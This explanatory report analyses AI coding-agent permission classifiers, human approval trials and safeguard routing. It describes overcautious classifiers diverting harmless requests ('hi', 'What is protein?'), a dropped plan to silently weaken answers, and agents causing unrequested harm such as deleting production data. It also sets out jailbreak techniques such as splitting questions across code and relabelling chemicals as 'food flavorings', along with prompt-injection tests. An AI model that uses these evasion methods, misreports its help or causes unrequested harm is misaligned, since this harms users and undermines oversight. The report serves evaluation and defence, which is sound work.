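Anthropic tried to measure harm in real sessions by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that allowed this use of their data. The model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

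These percentages measure safety more directly than any approval rate, but they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If there were equal numbers of manual and auto sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 2,625 auto ones, both groups would contain 63 sessions with serious harm, and auto mode would not have reduced serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and those working on production systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Anthropic avoided the problem of users choosing their own mode in a separate trial with 1,053 paid testers, which tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands.

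## Trials against human approval and outside attacks

Anthropic ran a trial with paid testers to find out whether auto mode's classifier was at least as safe as an average user answering permission prompts. It did this before making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

The 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, worked in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

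The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two cells in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

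Chance can't explain a gap this large. At 95% confidence, the testers' result is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 16%.

Adding manual prompts behind the classifier would have helped very little. In the table, the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so letting either check block a command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the two checks made independent errors, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

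### What the testers had at stake

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment. Testers on a fixed fee also have a reason to finish quickly. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and developers at work also face deadlines.

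It's unclear which of these effects is larger. But developers on their own projects would have to block dangerous commands 6.5 times as often as the testers did to match the classifier. The classifier would probably still outperform a typical user in a more realistic trial, although the margin might be different. The trial provides much less evidence about how it compares with an engineer who reads every command, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

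The figure for the classifier is less certain than you would expect from 1,053 cases, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only 20, each shown to about 50 testers, and auto mode blocked 18 of them every time, the result would be close to 89%. But it would be based on only 20 commands and compatible with a true rate anywhere from 70% to 97%.

Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

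The published result covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. It measured a false positive rate of 0.4% in March, but on an earlier version and on its own employees' work. A trial can measure both wrong approvals and wrong blocks if it includes legitimate and unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on such a mixture, under four prompt designs.

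Anthropic designed and published the comparison, and had a commercial interest in the outcome. No outside group seems to have published a replication by December 2026.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar requests tend to give each one less attention, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Consistent with this, testers in the trial blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

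In everyday use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. Late in a session, the testers rejected dangerous commands hardly more often than users reject ordinary ones. The two groups differ, but by then the content of a command seems to have barely affected whether testers approved it.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start, which could also explain some of the decline. Placing the dangerous prompt at random wouldn't fix this if only fast testers got that far, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the position.

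Another likely reason for the early approvals is that the prompts tell people too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, which is the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper traces 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI cite both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons users approve commands they don't understand.

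There is some evidence that developers behave similarly on their own projects. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review actions closely. The developers reported their own habits, the sample wasn't intended to be representative, and actions approved without close review aren't necessarily dangerous.

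*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make oversight worse if the reviewer's attention runs out. It relies on a model of tiring reviewers, not an experiment on people. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a filter sends a reviewer 90% of dangerous commands and so few harmless ones that the reviewer still blocks 17% of the dangerous commands they see, the rate early in the trial. The reviewer then blocks 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%, of all dangerous commands. Without the filter, a reviewer who has already answered 50 prompts blocks 5%. The filter triples the share blocked despite missing a tenth of dangerous commands, but 15% is still poor. This estimate assumes that reviewers who receive only suspicious commands read them no more carefully than the testers did, which may not be true.

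Microsoft similarly argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers (cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

Turning the prompts off without a replacement is worse. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran six coding agents, all on the same language model, through tasks that contained planted attacks. Attacks succeeded in 29.2% of trials when the agent's confirmation barriers were active and 95.6% when the agent skipped confirmations. The trials ran automatically, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how well people review prompts. If people approved 86% of the dangerous prompts, as the paid testers did, attacks would succeed about 87% of the time, assuming each blocked attack depended on one prompt. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have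 at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's study of flagged sessions covers users doing their own work, which avoids the trial's artificial setting. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic graded harm from 0, for something fully reversible such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company, and counted grades of 7 or more as serious. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

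These shares are hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or explain what triggers a flag. If an attempted deletion triggers one, a session in which auto mode blocked the deletion counts as a flagged session without harm, and the low figure partly reflects the classifier blocking harmful actions. If the systems flag a larger number of trivial events in auto mode, the extra harmless sessions lower the figure without any improvement in safety.

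The grading could also favour auto mode. The classifier's most common known mistake is treating a vague request as permission. A grading model that made the same mistake would classify the resulting harm as requested by the user and leave it out of the count. This could explain the whole gap only if the grader missed about 62% of the serious harm in auto mode sessions and none in the manual ones. An error that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gap.

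Users' choice of mode could produce the whole difference. Take two invented kinds of flagged session: work on production systems, where 10% of sessions contain serious harm, and other work, where 1% do. Assume that the mode has no effect on either. If 59% of manual sessions and 16% of auto mode sessions involve production systems, then

- manual: 0.59 × 10% + 0.41 × 1% = 6.3%
- auto mode: 0.16 × 10% + 0.84 × 1% = 2.4%

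Anthropic could test this explanation by comparing the two modes separately for each kind of work, or by assigning the mode at random. The published comparison does neither, so it is weaker evidence than the trial, although both results are in the same direction.

### Planted instructions in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts on each set-up. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment.

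| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission prompts off, average | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that the models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the first row is only weak evidence that auto mode helps. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left the classifier and the probe on tool results almost nothing to stop. The test therefore reveals hardly anything about how well they catch injected commands.

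In the Codex rows, moving from Full Access to Auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, a reduction of 69%. That change adds both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the reduction can't be attributed to the reviewer alone.

The comparison between the companies also does not show that auto mode is the better check, because GPT-5.6 Sol started from a much higher rate. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on July 17 and used its own browser connection in both products, without the protections in either company's browser extension. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, which could change the results.

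None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, so they may not be independent. If they were, the true success rate would be at most about 0.4% at 95% confidence. That limit would rise to about 4% if runs of the same scenario always had the same outcome, because the test would then amount to 72 independent cases.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the test, but a real attacker would tune an attack against the current model and its safeguards. After seeing the results, Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger claimed worked 80% of the time.

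### Attacks put directly in front of the classifier

To measure the classifier itself, testers have to give it dangerous actions whether or not the agent would have proposed them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this in a two-week pilot for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then changed the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had not shared.

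The main change gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On the attacks withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all attacks, shared and withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure is slightly flattering because Anthropic had worked on the shared attacks. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-back ones, the new version would miss

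0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

That is still a clear improvement, and the held-back attacks make it unlikely that the new version recognises only the examples Apollo shared. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes also blocked more legitimate work. It warns that 7% isn't an estimate for real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates, but it describes a tradeoff in when a classifier should intervene. Blocking a risky change as soon as an agent makes it can stop work that might never have caused harm, while waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to catch a harmful one. If an agent adds a password to a file, for example, an early check blocks the edit even though the developer may have intended to remove the password before sharing the code.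 A late check allows the edit but has to catch the upload. Apollo is developing its own product for monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of testing.

Neither outside test included human reviewers. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but of its published results, only those from the trial and the session study compare auto mode with manual review.

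### When the command text hides the harm

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement and focused on commands that look harmless. For instance, `make clean` runs a project's own clean-up instructions, which delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A person or classifier that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

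The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless underlying code. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe versions.

They then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, and kept the agent and the checking model the same. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what the command does and gives a language model a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the result if the model allows the command; otherwise it restores the workspace and sends the agent the reason. Harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the safe twins. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, it reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

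These rates don't describe auto mode as Anthropic's customers use it, because the researchers ran it with another company's agent model and used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. They also wrote the paired tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses. The comparison is still informative because only the approval system changed. In a further test, the researchers gave the checking model the whole conversation but no report of effects. Harm was 17.6%, and the model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Adding the report to the same set-up reduced harm to 7.8% and wrong blocks to 1.0%.

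The report might help human reviewers too, since they face the same bare command, but the researchers didn't test that.

Caper's checks took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the isolated run added about half a second to each allowed command. At that pace, 50 allowed commands would add about three minutes. Restoring the workspace can't retrieve data that has already left it, so Caper cuts off the network during the isolated run. This lets it examine an attempted upload before any data leaves, but a command that needs a live response from an outside service won't run normally. A malicious program might detect that it is in an isolated copy and do nothing harmful until it runs in the real workspace. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted in this way.

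## How classifiers chose which model answered after the Claude Fable 5 release

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used classifiers to decide which model would answer a request. Fable 5 answered most requests, but if a classifier flagged one as related to a subject such as cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. These built-in classifiers controlled model access based on the content of the conversation, whereas a gateway's grants control it based on who is asking. The classifiers also kept running while the model wrote its response, so they controlled response release too.

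### Training a classifier from written rules

The method dates from January 2025, when *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) presented it as a defense against universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer most of the harmful questions in a field. An untrained person would need many correct answers to make a chemical weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less dangerous.

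Anthropic's researchers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. Their example for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, add known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifiers on the result. To change what the classifiers block, they edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

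The 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the response. The second scored the response after every token and could stop it midway. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The test also exposed a programming error at the enforcement point, which let out up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

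The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A model guarded by a later version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

### Judging the answer together with the question

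A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two ways around this pair of classifiers. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across computer code and ask the model to reassemble and answer it, so that the input classifier received only harmless-looking fragments. Or the attacker could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

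The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the request while the model is still writing. It needed 50% more computation than the pair, so they turned it into a cascade. A model about a third of the size checked everything and passed roughly 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. Taking the larger classifier's cost as 1, the average cost is

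1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Most of the remaining savings therefore had to come from a cheaper first stage.

For this they used a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while reading and writing. If ψₜ stands for those numbers at token *t*, the probe's estimate of the probability of harm is

*p* = σ(*W* · ψₜ + *b*)

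Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In the researchers' worked example with two open models, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The training also deals with a weakness of the 2025 response classifier, which learned to give even a harmless opening the label of the finished response. The new method averages the probe's output over 16 tokens, so one odd token is less likely to trigger a flag. It also gives most weight to the places where the output most strongly indicates harm, so a harmless opening has little effect on training even if the response later becomes harmful.

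In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The combination catches more attacks because the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other.

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
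|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, without blocking anything, and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. That is about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured for their rebuilt version of the older design. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

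The saving in computation is much larger, with the final system using about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks of the older design in 695,000 attempts and one of the final system in 198,000. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%.

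### From 0.05% of requests to 5% of sessions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5, describes cyber safeguards in which a probe screens all traffic and a second model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, as well as distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

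This figure is a share of sessions, whereas the earlier 0.05% is a share of requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.26% of requests. That would still be five times the earlier rate, probably because Fable 5's rules were broader. The classifiers in the 2026 paper were meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic chose to release the model before it had a more precise filter. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for one would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

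An average over all sessions also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and all of them trigger a fallback, while 1% of the others do. The overall rate would be just under 4%, which fits Anthropic's statement, but no biology session would run entirely on Fable 5.

Fallback makes broad rules easier to tolerate because a flagged user still gets an answer. In the earlier example, missing a harmful request did 200 units of harm and wrongly blocking a harmless one did 20, so blocking was worthwhile when the probability of harm was above 9%. If a wrong fallback does only 2 units of harm, the threshold drops to 1%. The same classifier can then flag far more requests before the harm to users outweighs the benefit.

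This reasoning works only if the weaker model, Opus 4.8, is much less dangerous. In a test on Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed, Opus 4.8 produced a full working attack in 8.8% of trials. The model underlying Fable 5, tested without its safeguards, did so in 88.4%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore went too far in reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Most of the added danger is removed by falling back to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards for the rest.

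When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's web and mobile apps, the app automatically switches to another model and notifies the user. In Anthropic's main API, the request fails by default and the developer receives a category for the refusal. The developer can write code to retry with another model or ask Anthropic to switch automatically. A company with its own routing rules could use the category as one input, for instance by stopping an overnight job but sending a chat question to Opus 4.8.

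Counting refusals would miss most of the harmless questions that classifiers sent to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the prompts in Anthropic's test of harmless but sensitive requests. The test measures how often the model declines, so an answer from Opus 4.8 would presumably count as a success.

### How well the cyber safeguards held

Anthropic ran the safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. An attack may look like ordinary debugging for the first few steps, so a single check at the start would probably miss many attacks. With checks throughout the run, however, a security engineer doing legitimate work can lose the stronger model halfway through a job.

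Those runs did not try to evade the classifiers. When an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, none produced a harmful answer to a single cyber question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a much harder test, with skilled testers who could adapt their attacks. They developed their own jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one.

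Anthropic also reported in its launch announcement that a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that effort, about 100,000 attempts, targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants in both lacked direct API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it does not expect them to be unbreakable. It keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days to find attacks that get through. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have retained the private questions.

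### Users who lost the better model

Users began complaining on the day of the release. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes a developer who typed "hi" in Claude Code, received a greeting and was immediately switched to Opus 4.8. Other users reproduced the error. IlSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. In *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a writer at Understanding AI describes being downgraded after asking "What is protein?", although the same question worked later that week.

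The protein question and the "hi" case probably have different causes. Anthropic had deliberately blocked nearly all biology, so the classifier may have worked as designed on the protein question, in which case better training on the same rules wouldn't have helped. No rule covered greetings, so the "hi" case was a different kind of error. The classifier may have reacted to something else in the conversation, since Claude Code sends the model project instructions as well as the user's words. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on the later Claude Opus 5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, and any of it can trigger a fallback.

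Complaints like these can show that a type of error exists and that other people can reproduce it, but not how often it happens. If 1,000 out of a million sessions wrongly fell back to another model, the error rate would be 0.1%, yet up to 1,000 people could post complaints. People whose sessions went smoothly had little reason to post, and some users may not have noticed the switch.

Outside evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The benchmark isn't a sample of ordinary sessions, so this result is compatible with Anthropic's 5% figure, but it suggests that a company doing long scientific tasks could have had a rate several times the average.

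The evaluators also found that the switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response, so a program that reads only the response would attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. To keep the results interpretable, they reported one total for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and another that also included tasks both models worked on.

### The plan to weaken answers silently

Anthropic originally planned to apply one safeguard without telling users. Fable 5 would answer requests about building frontier language models, such as designing chips or training infrastructure, but Anthropic would limit the quality of its help. Anthropic worried that the model would speed up other companies' development of powerful AI without comparable precautions.

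Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have had a much larger share of their requests affected, about 3% if together they sent 1% of all traffic, or about 30% if they sent 0.1%.

Weakening answers silently may be more secure than visibly switching models. Like an agent that keeps retrying in auto mode, an attacker who tries enough wordings will probably get one past the classifier. If the switch is visible, the attacker can immediately tell which wording worked and reuse it. When answers are weakened silently instead, they all look plausible, so the attacker has to test each one, which may be expensive if testing means training a model.

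Legitimate users face the same uncertainty. A researcher who gets poor code from Fable 5 can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the safeguard intervened, so they have no reason to appeal. The classifier's developer then gets fewer error reports, which makes false positives harder to find. Academics comparing models can't know whether they have measured Fable 5's ability. Even a very low false positive rate can make users doubt every weak answer if nobody can identify the affected ones.

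Anthropic dropped its plan for covert limits about a day after launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that the affected requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised.

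ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, warned in a statement reproduced under the title *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that visibility would make the safeguards easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. A classifier that has to withstand repeated, informed attempts to evade it must have its threshold set to flag more borderline requests. Anthropic accepted the additional false positives and gave users ways to report mistaken flags, including a thumbs-down button on the fallback notice.

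### What changed over the summer

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after the launch and later restored it. AInauten, an AI news site, links the suspension to US export restrictions and reports that Fable 5 returned with stricter safeguards, mainly for coding and cybersecurity. The launch figure of under 5% may therefore not apply to the period after its return.

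Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August 7 update, describes the first published improvement to the classifiers and reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's own tests. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the biology classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

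An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks implies that most of the original ones were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. But the figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't measure the change in the false positive rate. If 1,000 biology requests had triggered a fallback before and 150 did afterwards, a reader couldn't tell from this figure alone how many of the 150 were legitimate, or whether some of the other 850 were dangerous requests that now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate.

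Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a similar number for Fable 5.1 in September, with 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic says that it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so the September biology figure probably describes the August improvement again, and the two should not be multiplied. The 60% reduction appears to be new, but "some users" doesn't specify how many people benefited.

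These changes came while Anthropic was also changing the models, the rules and the fallback model, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them. There was also no comparison group whose flagged requests Anthropic refused outright. The case does show that a company can greatly reduce fallbacks within two months of a release by rewriting the rules and retraining, though this was possible partly because the original rules were so broad.

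### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, could use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists Mythos 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals several models with looser biology safeguards.

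OpenAI has a comparable arrangement called Daybreak. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, a developer's guide, describes two tiers: Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as malware analysis and finding flaws in one's own code, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks such as a penetration test that a client has ordered. Applicants must prove their identity and explain their purpose, and approval for Blue doesn't include Red. OpenAI kept this division for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak.

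The case for verified access is that a request's content alone often doesn't show whether it is for legitimate work or an attack. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which researchers make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to build a weapon could therefore send identical requests. Information about the sender might distinguish them where no text classifier could.

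The earlier formula for the share of correct blocks gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. If one in 1,000 requests from the public is dangerous, a flagged request has about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. If verification lowers the rate to one in 100,000, that chance falls to about 0.018%. If allowing a dangerous request does 200 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.5%, so a company should block flagged requests from the public and allow those from verified users.

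This argument is weaker for the worst harms. If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold falls to 0.0001%, and a company should block both groups. Lifting safeguards for verified users then makes sense only if verification is extremely reliable, or if other measures such as logging and human review reduce the danger further.

Verification can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026 and used the unfiltered models. A later review with Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. After setting aside those from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate attack tests, staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The exemption seems to have done no harm, but the people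 with access had passed a hiring process rather than a check designed for this risk.

Another objection is that honest users may not get verified. Applications to Daybreak Blue typically take several business days, and users need a hardware security key. OpenAI's cyber classifier has flagged routine work because of words such as "secrets" and "token", and some of the affected users could not complete the verification that would have solved the problem. Students and independent researchers may also find it harder to prove a professional purpose than people at large companies.

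Another objection is that Anthropic itself sets the tiers. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He was criticising the original silent safeguard, but making it visible didn't remove the difference in access. The conflict of interest is less direct in biology, because Anthropic does not mainly compete with vaccine laboratories, although it has its own drug-design work. An outside body could decide who qualifies, but then another organisation would have to protect applicants' data and make correct decisions.

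Tiers control only the access that Anthropic grants. Anthropic's system card warns that a highly capable state attacker would have a significant chance of obtaining the unguarded model, for instance by stealing the weights. Classifiers and identity checks could not then stop the attacker's requests, because the model would be running outside Anthropic's systems.

### A check that doesn't block anything

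Since June, Anthropic has also run a check that does not affect which model answers. Business Today reported in October 2026 on this "self-assessment", in which Claude evaluates the conversation immediately after writing a response. Claude writes a short note, hidden from users, that can give a category of harm, a priority, a reason and whether Claude refused. Anthropic uses these notes for monitoring and later review, while the real-time safeguards handle blocking.

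On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier. If the classifier caught 80% of truly harmful conversations, self-assessment's recall would be about 62% (0.78 × 80%), or higher if it also caught some that the classifier missed.

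A false positive rate of 1% would be a serious problem for a check that blocks conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of those it flags would actually be harmful. If the flagged conversations went to reviewers instead, they would have fewer than 1,100 to read out of 100,000, including most of the harmful ones.

Self-assessment has two limits as a safeguard. It runs after the response, so a user may already have the harmful text before the note is ready. The model also judges its own conversation, and a jailbreak may have just misled it, so its errors are likely to occur in the cases that matter most. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it. A separate classifier can also fail, but an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model.
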